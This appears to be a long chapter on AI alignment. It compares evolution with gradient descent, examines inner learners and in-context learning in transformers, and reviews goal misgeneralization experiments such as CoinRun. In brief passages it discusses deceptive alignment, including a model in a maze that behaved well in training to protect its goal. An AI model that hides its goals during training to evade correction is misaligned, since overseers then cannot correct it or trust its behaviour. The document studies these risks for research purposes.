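In 1961, Motoo Kimura made an early estimate of how much information natural selection adds to the genome. If one individual in 1,024 carries an allele and selection spreads it to everyone, the chance that a randomly chosen individual carries it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty, a gain of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. For the allele to spread, individuals without it have to die or leave fewer offspring, and a population can sustain only so many such losses, which limits how fast it can gain information. Kimura estimated the rate at about 0.29 bits per generation, or roughly 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began over 500 million years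 ago.

Robert Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) applied a limit of this kind to the brain. Worden estimated that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee's by at most 5 kilobytes (40,000 bits) of genetic design information. If the two lineages separated six million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 240,000 generations since, so the limit works out to about a sixth of a bit per generation.

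David MacKay, in his 2003 textbook on information theory, found that sex can greatly increase the rate at which a population gains information through natural selection. In his model, a genome has G genes, each either good or bad. An individual's fitness is its number of good genes, and the less fit half of each generation dies. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex and on the order of the square root of G bits with it.

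In a genome of 10,000 genes, where each gene is good with probability 0.5, the number of good genes varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. If selection removes the half of the population with the fewest good genes, the average rises by about 0.8 standard deviations, or about 40 good genes. If mating then shuffles the genes thoroughly, the next generation has nearly the full spread again, and selection can repeat the gain. Without sex, the survivors produce near copies of themselves, the variation soon runs out, and further gains depend on new mutations.

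If we measure information by how far the genome has moved from a random one, the 40 good genes gained in the first generation are worth about half a bit in total, not 40 bits, because each gene's chance of being good has risen only from 0.5 to 0.504. By the time 90% of the genes are good, a generation adds only about 24 good genes, but these are worth around 76 bits because they take the genome further into a range that random genomes almost never reach.

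Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) use a measure of this kind for whole populations, comparing the gene frequencies that selection produces with those that would arise without it. They prove that information can't accumulate faster than the population size multiplied by the cost of selection. They also find that holding a single gene in one state takes much more selection than maintaining a bit of information spread over many genes with weak effects.

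These limits differ because they apply to different quantities, so "one bit per generation" is not a law of nature. Even so, 5 kilobytes of plain English is about 850 words, which an adult can read in under four minutes. People take in information far faster than selection added it to their ancestors' genomes, which is one measurable sense in which they exceed selection. (Bits can be counted for reinforcement learning too, where a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit per answer.) But counting bits doesn't measure how much each one matters. A few bits that lengthened childhood or enlarged the cortex could have changed what a person can learn far more than reading 850 words would.

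### Innate rewards and the learning brain

The genome is also far too small to list the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections. Adults must therefore learn much of what they know during their lifetimes. In the account given by Byrnes, whose doubts about the white-box argument came up earlier, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits that respond to things like sweetness, pain and warmth. Signals from these circuits train the cortex and other regions, which start life with little specific content. The innate circuits are closer to a grader than natural selection is, because they score an individual brain's activity many times a day, while it is still learning.

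In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk on how reinforcement learning applies to natural agents, de Font-Reaulx (2026) gives a simple example of such training, in which a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese. Temporal-difference learning compares what the mouse expected with what it got, using the formula δ = r + V(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward, V(s) is the value the mouse assigns to the sound, and V(s′) is the value of what follows. If the mouse expected nothing and the cheese is worth 1, δ is 1 and V(s) rises to 1. The next time, the mouse expects the cheese, so δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and V(s) doesn't change.

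A child's first ice cream is a similar case. No ancestor ate ice cream and no gene represents it, but innate circuits respond to its sugar and fat, and the child comes to want it. An adult may know that a diet drink has no calories and still enjoy its sweetness. The adult seems to know something about the drink that the innate response to sweetness doesn't register. Like Dretske's magnet, the circuit responds to a sign that used to go with something useful, and it need not have a false belief about calories to do so. The comparison is between what the adult and the circuit can each distinguish.

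On De Font-Reaulx's view, the mind treats reward signals as evidence about how valuable things are, much as it treats signals from the retina as evidence about how far away things are. It does not aim at the reward signals themselves. Someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and then wants it less has revised an estimate of its value by reasoning, without a new reward. Someone who pressed a button to stimulate their reward circuits directly would be giving themselves misleading evidence about value, like someone creating an optical illusion on purpose.

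This would explain why people can distrust their own cravings. The circuit needn't have beliefs for this to work, just as a retina needs no beliefs about distance. It is less clear what the signals are evidence of. De Font-Reaulx defines the target, "basic value", by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity regulates motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. He also shows that learning will reach the right values only if the signals are right on average. If healthy eating is what matters but the signal tracks sugar, learning may not reach the right values, and nothing in the signal would reveal the error.

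### Where evolution and gradient descent differ

Quintin Pope, Belrose's co-author on the white-box essay, thinks we can learn roughly nothing from analogies with evolution about how hard it is to align a trained model. His main reason is that selection and gradient descent change different things. Selection changes the genome, which sets up a brain's learning rules and reward circuits, much like the code that programmers write before training. Gradient descent changes the weights, which store what the model has learned, much like the connections in a brain. Children don't inherit the connections their parents learned, so each child has to form its own.

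Pope concludes that people today are new brains, trained from the start on different experience, rather than ancestral humans behaving differently in new surroundings. Safety researchers who ask how a model will behave after release are comparing one trained system in two situations, and two systems with different training will usually differ by more. The history of contraception only partly fits this description. Many of the women who took the pill in the 1960s had grown up before it existed, so each was one trained brain in a new situation. But they brought to that situation what their own lives had taught them, which makes them a better example of learning from innate rewards than of learning by selection.

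Pope also argues that selection could not have given our ancestors a desire for genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it for a reward circuit to attach to, whereas human values appear throughout a language model's training data. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* uses the same fact about ancestral minds to predict that trained models will usually end up with the wrong goals. Both inferences go too far. A model that has a concept of what people want could come to pursue it, whereas our ancestors could not have pursued genetic fitness. But having the concept doesn't ensure that the model will pursue it, since many biologists understand genetic fitness and have no interest in maximizing their own.

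The unfinished post *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long used evolution to argue that AI systems will acquire goals nobody intended. It compares what natural selection and gradient descent can build. The post accepts that genes correspond to weights, which Pope would not, but points out that a gene can act repeatedly over a lifetime, while in most language models each weight acts only once for each word the model produces. An internal search has to loop through many candidates, so selection should build one more easily than gradient descent does.

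This argument has two problems. A language model generates one word at a time and takes its earlier words as input, so it can loop through its own text even if it can't loop within a single step. The writer also argues that gradient descent improves each weight separately, and so can't easily build parts that depend on each other. Each derivative does treat the other weights as fixed, but it depends on their current values, and over many steps parts of a network can adapt to one another. The writer stopped work on the post after finding a paper that seemed to refute it, but later decided that the paper didn't. The claim that selection builds loops more easily than gradient descent does is plausible, but so far it rests only on argument, since it hasn't been measured.

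### The argument without a knower

Much of the argument from evolution holds without assuming that selection knows or wants anything. Two aims can lead to the same behaviour while conditions stay the same. A process that keeps or discards creatures according to results will then keep either aim, depending on which variants arise. If conditions change so that the two aims lead to different behaviour, the creature follows the aim it has. This happened when the pill let people satisfy their sex drive without having children.

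Intelligence matters because people used it to change the conditions they live in. They invented the contraceptive pill, and it spread across much of the world within a couple of generations, which is very little time for selection to have an effect. Selection still acts on people, though, so if those who want more children have more of them, and the wish is partly heritable, it will become more common.

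Evolution produced creatures with aims of their own, but it gives us no example of creatures that kept those aims by deceiving the process that made them. The model in the maze behaved well in training to protect its goal. Our ancestors didn't know that selection existed, so they did not have children to protect their real desires from it.

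## Transformers that learn from examples in a prompt

Gradient descent learns from examples during training, and the model it trains can also learn from examples in a prompt. Given the pairs "2 → 7", "5 → 16" and "1 → 4" and then the number 6, a capable language model will answer 19, although nobody has stated the rule (triple the number and add one) and the model's weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning, and it lets researchers compare how a model and gradient descent learn from the same examples.

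In a 2022 online discussion of models that imitate people, Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that training would come to favour models that learn better than the procedure that trained them. The argument treats training as a kind of statistical inference. Kosoy predicted that hypotheses that are themselves agents, and more "epistemically sophisticated" than the outer loop (the training procedure), would eventually beat hypotheses that simply describe a person.

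### A prior that favours short descriptions

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each, called the prior. When data arrive, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Under a simplicity prior, a hypothesis that takes L bits to write down starts with a weight of about 2^(−L), so one that is 30 bits longer than a rival starts about a billion times less probable. But if the longer hypothesis gives each word in the data twice the probability that the rival does, it catches up after 30 words and then pulls ahead.

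Kosoy assumed that training a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, works roughly like this. If the data are things people write, the hypothesis that describes them exactly has to include a human brain. The networks of 2022 were too small to contain one, so the true hypothesis was missing from the set. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of AXRP, Kosoy told Filan why this matters. Suppose a learner sees one bit a day, and one of its hypotheses is right about the even days, but none is right about the odd days. The learner may never settle on the hypothesis that is right about the even days, because each hypothesis's score depends on both even and odd days.

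As networks grow, a brain will eventually fit in one, but a brain takes so many bits to describe that its prior weight is tiny. But brains aren't random. Evolution, a limited energy supply and other factors shaped them, so a learner that understood the rest of the world could infer a good deal about them instead of storing every detail.

Kosoy thought the obvious way to do this, using a hypothesis that simulates the world, including brains, would fail. It needs too much computation, and it also needs what she calls bridge rules. The laws of physics may be short, but they describe fields and particles, whereas a learner has to predict its camera input or, for a language model, the next word. Bridge rules translate one into the other, and they are enormously complicated.

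She gave Filan the example of an AI whose camera someone covers with a towel. The AI could hypothesize that ordinary physics holds except when every pixel is black, at which point some physical constant changes. For a learner that describes everything in terms of its own camera, "every pixel is black" is a short condition, so adding this exception takes only a few extra bits. A physicist would reject the hypothesis because nothing in physics makes one camera special.

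A third kind of hypothesis is a reasoner that forms beliefs better than the outer loop does. Its code could be fairly short, and it could work out how people behave while it runs. Kosoy added that it would be an agent, because in the mathematical theories she has worked on, reasoning this well cannot be fully separated from pursuing goals. Such an agent would imitate people for its own reasons, and it might stop if those reasons no longer applied.

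On this account, "more epistemically sophisticated than the outer loop" has a fairly definite meaning. The outer loop is a Bayesian learner with a crude prior, and the agent has a better prior, so the agent gives higher probabilities to what comes next. But the agent's advantage is limited because the learner already includes it among its hypotheses. If the agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, the learner gives any data at least 2^(−1,000) times the probability that the agent gives it. The learner's total loss therefore exceeds the agent's by at most 1,000 bits, even over a trillion words. The agent predicts much better than rival hypotheses, and better than the learner early on, but once the learner has put most of its weight on the agent, the two make nearly the same predictions.

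Kosoy could not derive a concrete milestone from the argument, and thought it plausible that the language models of the time had not reached that point. Another participant had described them as planners only because they imitate people who plan. The evidence was that it was much easier to get such a model to solve a problem by having it imitate a person solving one than by making the solution necessary for predicting what somebody would write. The danger also depends on the step from good reasoning to agency, which relies on theories that few people outside Kosoy's field use.

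### Training as Bayesian inference

When someone asked Kosoy why transformers should behave like a Bayesian learner with a simplicity prior, she explained what kind of prior she meant but gave little evidence that training follows one. The best-known evidence concerns much smaller networks. *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) measures how often stochastic gradient descent, started from different random weights, produces a network that gives a particular set of answers on new test items, and compares that frequency with a second probability.

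The second probability involves no gradient descent. It is the fraction of networks with randomly drawn weights that give that same set of answers, counting only networks that get every training example right. This is a Bayesian posterior, with the random draw as the prior. Nobody could draw enough networks to measure it directly, so Mingard and colleagues approximated it. They found that the two probabilities agreed well over many orders of magnitude and that both favoured simple functions.

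If that holds in general, gradient descent mostly finds the kinds of solution common among the weights that fit the data, and the path it takes matters less. But it is uncertain how far the result carries over to language models. They never fit their training text perfectly, so discarding every network that makes an error would leave none.

A perfect match would not show that gradient descent has beliefs either. The posterior gives a probability to each of many networks, whereas a training run ends with one, and the probabilities appear only when somebody counts the results of many runs. Such frequencies don't require beliefs, just as a fair die lands on six about a sixth of the time without believing anything about the result. Kosoy wrote part of her argument as a monologue in which the outer loop wakes up expecting a simple world and is puzzled by what it finds. The argument works just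 as well without the monologue, because it needs only a claim about which models training tends to produce.

### Short programs and fast programs

Another reply was that the best guide to how hard a better learner is to find may be its running time rather than the length of its description. The reason given was that there are many simple ways to turn extra computation into better results, but few ways to get better results without much more computation by making a program more complicated. Gradient descent is very short to describe but takes an enormous amount of computation, while the model has to do its own learning with the far smaller amount it performs when it runs. By a common estimate, training on a word takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, because training also has to compute derivatives. Training on a trillion words therefore takes about thirty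 million times as much computation as running the model on a prompt of 100,000 words.

Kosoy first took this as a proposal to penalise slow models and doubted that it would work. Emulating a brain already takes so much computation that an agent would add little, so only an extreme penalty would exclude the agent. After the respondent explained that the point was about prediction, Kosoy answered that her prior already limited computation. It excludes hypotheses that need too much computation, or gives them less weight, and favours short descriptions among the rest.

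A third participant pointed out that ordinary training doesn't reward a method for being faster than gradient descent. Speed matters only because a method must be fast enough to fit into the network. Among methods that fit, techniques such as weight decay favour the simpler ones, which may also happen to be faster. Running time would then matter much more if good learners only just fit than if many of them fit easily. How easily they fit depends on the task. For one simple task, researchers have measured what a trained network can do in a dozen layers.

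### One attention layer as one gradient step

A transformer processes its prompt in a series of layers. Each layer includes an operation called attention, which updates the numbers stored at each position in the prompt by adding a weighted sum of numbers from other positions. The weights depend on how well the positions match, and a function called softmax normally rescales them to add up to 1. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that an attention layer without softmax can do exactly what one step of gradient descent does.

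Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), followed by the query 4. Gradient descent can fit the formula y = wx to the three pairs. If w starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the loss is half the average squared error, the first step moves w to 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×6)/3, or about 0.93. The prediction for the query is then 4w, or about 3.73.

The attention layer gets the same number without computing w. It multiplies the query by each input to get 4, 8 and 12, then uses these as weights on the outputs 2, 4 and 6. The weighted sum is 8 + 32 + 72 = 112, and multiplying by 0.1/3 again gives 3.73.

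This is well short of the right answer, 8. But the layer also replaces each output in the prompt with the part the first step left unexplained, so 2, 4 and 6 become about 1.07, 2.13 and 3.2. A second layer does the same calculation with these remainders and adds 1.99, bringing the prediction to 5.72. Two steps of gradient descent would reach exactly the same prediction by changing the weight instead of the data.

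This shows that suitable attention weights exist, but not that training would find them, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by training a single layer on a stream of new regression tasks. Each task had its own randomly drawn linear rule, ten example pairs with ten-dimensional inputs, and a query. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step, including on inputs larger or smaller than any in training. Its weights also matched the constructed ones, apart from harmless differences in scale. Training also gave the layer a learning rate suited to this family of tasks.

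Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimizers, and the models fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But the learned optimizer's objective is to fit a linear rule to ten points, and the optimizer is nothing like the agent in Kosoy's argument. A one-layer model only matches one step of gradient descent, though models with several layers improved on plain gradient descent by correcting for the loss curving more sharply in some directions than in others.

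### Gradient descent and Newton's method at condition number 100

The loss in a regression problem can be pictured as a valley. If the valley is long and narrow, gradient descent has to take short steps to avoid overshooting across it, and those steps are far too short to make good progress along it. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures how narrow the valley is.

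Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The best fixed step size for gradient descent is then 2/(100 + 1), and each step multiplies the size of the error in both directions by 99/101. Cutting the error by a factor of a million takes n steps, where (99/101)ⁿ = 10⁻⁶. This gives n = ln(10⁶)/ln(101/99) = 13.82/0.0200, or about 690.

Newton's method uses the curvature itself. The solution requires the inverse of S, the matrix of curvatures. The iterative version starts with a rough guess M at the inverse and repeatedly replaces M with 2M − MSM. In a direction with curvature s, where m is the guess at 1/s, the relative error is 1 − sm. After an update, it is 1 − s(2m − sm²), which equals (1 − sm)². Each iteration therefore squares the error, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001.

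If Newton's method starts from the point that gradient descent reaches after one step, k iterations give exactly the same result as 2ᵏ gradient steps. A millionfold reduction takes 690 gradient steps. Nine iterations match only 512 steps and ten match 1,024, so Newton's method needs ten. At a condition number of 1,000, gradient descent would need about 6,900 steps and Newton's method only 13 iterations.

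Counting steps overstates the advantage of Newton's method. With 20 unknowns, a gradient step takes about 400 multiplications once S is known, while a Newton iteration multiplies two pairs of 20-by-20 matrices, which takes about 16,000. The totals are roughly 276,000 for gradient descent and 160,000 for Newton's method, so most of the advantage disappears. Still, a transformer has a fixed number of layers but can do many multiplications at once within each layer, so a few large steps suit it better than many small ones.

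### What trained transformers do on the same problem

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, found that training produces roughly this. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with ordinary softmax attention on random regression problems with 20 unknowns and up to 40 examples. To measure progress at each layer, they froze the network and trained a small readout to predict the answer from that layer's output. They then found how many steps of gradient descent, or of Newton's method, gave errors most similar to the readout's.

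From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer made roughly as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially from layer to layer, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

Fu and colleagues also used inputs with a condition number of 100, and randomly changed the directions of high and low curvature for each prompt, so that no single correction stored in the weights could work for all of them. The transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, whereas gradient descent needed around 2,000 steps. Both figures are higher than in the calculation above because a few dozen random inputs usually have a higher condition number than the distribution they come from, and because Fu and colleagues started Newton's method from a cruder guess.

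The evidence comes from the transformer's results and doesn't establish the mechanism behind them. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method (one that uses curvature), since BFGS, another method of that type, matched it in much the same way. They prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations, but the trained network progresses about three times as fast as their construction, which does one iteration per layer, so the network presumably works differently. They also report a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly, which blurs the distinction between the two methods. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, prove that transformers can also approximate second-order methods for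 logistic regression, where the output is a probability. Both proofs show what a transformer can do, but training might not find such solutions.

Still, a training method that uses only slopes produced a network that solves these problems in far fewer steps than the same kind of method would need. The model exceeds gradient descent only in speed, because gradient descent reaches the same least-squares solution if it runs long enough. No learner can do better on average from the same examples when, as here, they contain no noise and the rules are drawn evenly in all directions.

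The result also bears on the dispute about running time, because it shows that for linear regression, a better learner than gradient descent fits into twelve layers and ordinary training produces it. But linear regression is an unusually favourable case, because mathematicians have long known a short, fast and exact method for it, and nobody has such a method for predicting what people will write.

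How well a trained network learns from examples also depends on its architecture, so it can't be inferred from the update rule alone. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, on the same problems in the same way. Its errors were much larger than the transformer's, about as large as those of Newton's method after only five iterations, and it fitted recent examples better than earlier ones. They suspect that this is because an LSTM has limited memory, whereas attention can reach every earlier example.

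### Models trained on ordinary text

These transformers were trained only on regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that large language models learn from their prompts through similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. According to Fu and colleagues, researchers who studied actual language models disagree with each other. Dai and colleagues concluded from experiments on language tasks that a model learning from its prompt behaves much like one that has been fine-tuned, or trained further by gradient descent, on the same examples. Shen and colleagues argued in the same year that real language models do not learn from prompts by gradient descent.

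One reason for doubt is that the order of the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answers. A gradient step on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, but not a method that updates on one example after another, which would also depend on order.

Researchers can test whether a model learns more from facts in its prompt or from fine-tuning on the same facts without knowing how either process works. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) invented facts that could not have appeared in any model's training text. They either fine-tuned a model on these facts or put them all into its prompt, then asked questions that required some inference. For example, if the facts included a statement that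 one made-up animal is more dangerous than another, the question might be which of the two is less dangerous. The model generally handled such reversals and simple deductions better when the facts were in the prompt, though there were exceptions.

This is a better test of which procedure learns more than the regression results, since it measures the conclusions each draws from a fixed set of facts and not the number of steps it takes to reach them. It only partly separates the model from gradient descent, though, because fine-tuning starts from the same trained model and benefits from everything it has already learned. The main difference is when the inference takes place. A model with the facts in its prompt can combine them while it works on the question. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights before any question has come up, to make the given sentences more likely, and a sentence missing from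 the data has no direct effect on the gradient. Lampinen and colleagues also had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and added them to the fine-tuning data. This improved fine-tuning's results, which suggests that gradient descent had been able to store these conclusions but had not been producing them.

### Learned update rules

A trained network can often learn faster than the process that trained it because it has less to learn. OpenAI trained the controller for its robot hand, Dactyl, with a general-purpose reinforcement-learning rule on simulated hands with different physical properties. The controller had a memory and could adapt to an unfamiliar hand while handling an object, probably with far less experience than the general rule would have needed to retrain it. But the general rule can also train a network to play a video game, which the controller can't learn to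 do.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same arrangement in companies and markets. A slow outer process, such as bankruptcy, selects on results that matter, while a faster inner process learns from substitutes that may be misleading. In the essay's example, a business owner's only feedback is whether the company goes bankrupt, so millions of decisions together yield one bit of information. Managers who can predict the effects of particular decisions learn much faster, but their predictions can be wrong in ways that only bankruptcy reveals. Learning more efficiently therefore doesn't make the inner process more accurate about what the outer one selects for.

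The update rule can also be learned. People designed nearly all the rules in common use, including the policy-gradient rule that trained the coding model. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh and colleagues trained a network to do part of that job. The network receives a record of an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and produces targets for the agent's next update. Gradient descent moves the agent towards those targets. Over many agents' lifetimes, a second level of gradient descent adjusts the network so that the agents it trains earn more reward.

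The rule was learned from experience with 57 Atari games. On those games, agents trained with it earned more reward after a given amount of play than agents trained with rules designed by people. The rule also did well on games that were not used to discover it. The second result matters more, because a rule could do well on the original games just by being fitted to them.

Such a comparison has to specify whether to count the experience used to find the learner. An agent trained with the learned rule may need less play to reach a given score, but finding the rule took the experience of many earlier agents. Similarly, von Oswald's trained layer can make use of ten examples because gradient descent had already processed a long stream of regression tasks. The trained model learns a new task faster than the procedure that produced it, but if the earlier tasks also count, its efficiency is part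 of what gradient descent achieved with them.

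## CoinRun: two goals that earn the same reward

A model that learns quickly can still learn the wrong thing, and so can a model with very little ability. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents handle levels they have never played. The agent starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Some of the obstacles between them move, and touching any obstacle kills the agent. The agent earns a reward only by collecting the coin. The level ends when the agent collects the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

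In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but its apparent goal is the wrong one. An agent that got stuck would have shown a capability failure instead.

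A moved coin often lies on the agent's way, so it is hard to tell how often the agents went for it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A baseline that only chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a different baseline, a policy that treats the coin as invisible, so those agents may not have been completely indifferent to it.

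Different parts of the same agent also seem to have learned different goals. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. So the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, while the actor's behaviour fits the goal of moving right.

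### Resolution

The reward in CoinRun was correct. The game rewards the agent only for touching the coin, so an agent that ran past it would have earned nothing. But in the training levels, an agent couldn't reach the end without touching the coin, so fetching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right all earned the same reward.

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π over the distribution of training levels. Two policies π₁ and π₂ are indistinguishable by reward when J(π₁) = J(π₂). The reward signal therefore divides all policies into groups with equal expected return, and its resolution is how fine that division is. One signal has finer resolution than another if it splits at least one of the other's groups and merges none of them.

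An agent that never dies could follow any of these four policies: fetch the coin, go to the wall, keep moving right, or stand still. A coin is worth 10. If the coin is always at the end, the first three policies earn 10 and standing still earns 0, so reward sorts the policies into two groups. If the coin is in a random place in 2% of levels, and moving right happens to collect it in 59% of those, fetching the coin still earns 10, but moving right earns an average of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.9, or about 9.92. There are then three groups, with going to the wall and moving right still together because they lead to the same path in any level with a solid wall.

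The reward function was the same in both cases, so resolution depends on the reward function and the data together. Fodor's problem of traits that always occur together becomes practical here because experimenters can move the coin.

A similar problem arises in reverse when researchers try to infer a reward function from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. Even unlimited data can't distinguish the functions in a group, so the true reward is only partially identifiable. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both states has the same average as a reward of 2 in A and 0 in B, so watching an expert choose whether to take the action can't tell us which reward function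 the expert has. If the action led to A 90% of the time in a new environment, its average reward would be 1 under the first function and 1.8 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues add that such ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same result in the intended use. Coarse resolution can be harmless for the same reason. An agent that only plays levels with the coin at the end will do as well by moving right as by seeking the coin.

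### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and randomizing it in more levels helped further.

This is a surprisingly small share. If a training batch held 32 levels, the chance that none of them had a moved coin would be 0.98³², or about 52%, and such a batch would contain nothing to separate the two goals. A moved coin also separates them only if moving right misses it. At the rate Armstrong and colleagues measured, that happens with about 41% of moved coins, or 0.8% of all levels, so about 77% of batches would contain no such level. But Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million time steps, which is at least 200,000 attempts at a level, so an agent would meet a separating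 level about 1,600 times or more.

Still, the two goals differ by less than 1% in expected return, and training rarely finds the very best policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as distinguishing if some policy that is best for the unintended goal is not best for the intended one. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training guarantees only a policy within ε of the best possible return. The paper proves that if the share of distinguishing levels is no more than ε, training could produce a policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy, and the 2% experiment suggests that training often does better than the guarantee.

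It doesn't always, though. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Presumably a mouse that heads for the corner first loses little time if the cheese is nearby, so the two goals earn nearly the same reward even though the cheese often moves.

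*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in which the reward did contain the relevant information. An agent earned a point for each apple, lost one whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It was trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples. It had never earned points for shields, but preferring them had barely reduced its reward in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

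One remedy is to train the agent on levels where it does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define regret as the gap between an agent's expected return on a level and the best achievable return there. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin has moved, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep producing such levels until the agent changes. Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best by this standard is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. In their maze experiments, the regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on a fixed mix, but still sometimes failed. The method also requires that designers can generate levels that separate the two goals and that the reward is correct in those levels.

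Armstrong and colleagues tried to supply the missing information without any new reward. Their system used unrewarded levels with moved coins to form two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis. That choice gives the system one bit of information, which is enough to decide between two goals that earn the same reward. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The company that published the result owns the algorithm, which makes the result hard for others to check.

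### What decides between policies with equal reward

According to Shah and colleagues, when two goals earn the same reward, which one the model learns depends on its inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial weights. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and update rule to favor some solutions over others that score equally well.

We can adapt the small model from the coding example to show this. The probability of moving right is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = uc + vr. The input r is always 1, so v is a general preference for moving right. The input c is 0.1 if the coin is to the right and −0.1 if it is to the left. These values are small because a coin takes up few pixels. An agent with u = 40 and v = 0 follows the coin, and an agent with u = 0 and v = 4 just runs right. In training the coin is always to the right, so both agents have z = 4, move right 98% of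 the time and earn the same reward.

However, each training step changes v ten times as much as u, because the derivative of log p is (1 − p) × 0.1 for u and (1 − p) × 1 for v. If both start at 0, training reaches z = 4 with u at about 0.4 and v at about 3.96. Moving the coin to the left lowers z only to 3.92, so the agent still runs right 98% of the time.

Equal reward therefore doesn't imply equal gradients. This is also true of policies that fail in different ways. Two agents may each get the coin in 80% of levels, with one falling into lava in the rest and the other running into monsters. They are in the same group, but their failures will change their weights differently.

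The starting point matters as well. Suppose earlier training on some other game left the agent with u = 30 and v = 0. Training then reaches z = 4 with u at about 30.1 and v at about 0.99. With the coin on the left, z is −2.02, and the agent goes left towards the coin about 88% of the time. Its reward in training is the same as before. (Weight decay would gradually erode this preference, because it shrinks both weights and the reward then rebuilds mostly v.)

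The order of the data matters because, as in the coding example, training steps get smaller as success becomes reliable. Once the agent succeeds reliably by using one feature, later examples change the agent little. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the effect of order on a larger scale, and notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's behaviour in new situations. It tests agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether an agent's behaviour there can be predicted from how it was trained.

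Even when very many policies would score equally well, it can be possible to predict which one training will produce, because inductive bias can strongly favour one of them. In CoinRun, agents trained from different random seeds consistently behaved the same way. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape, although the reward had never favoured either.

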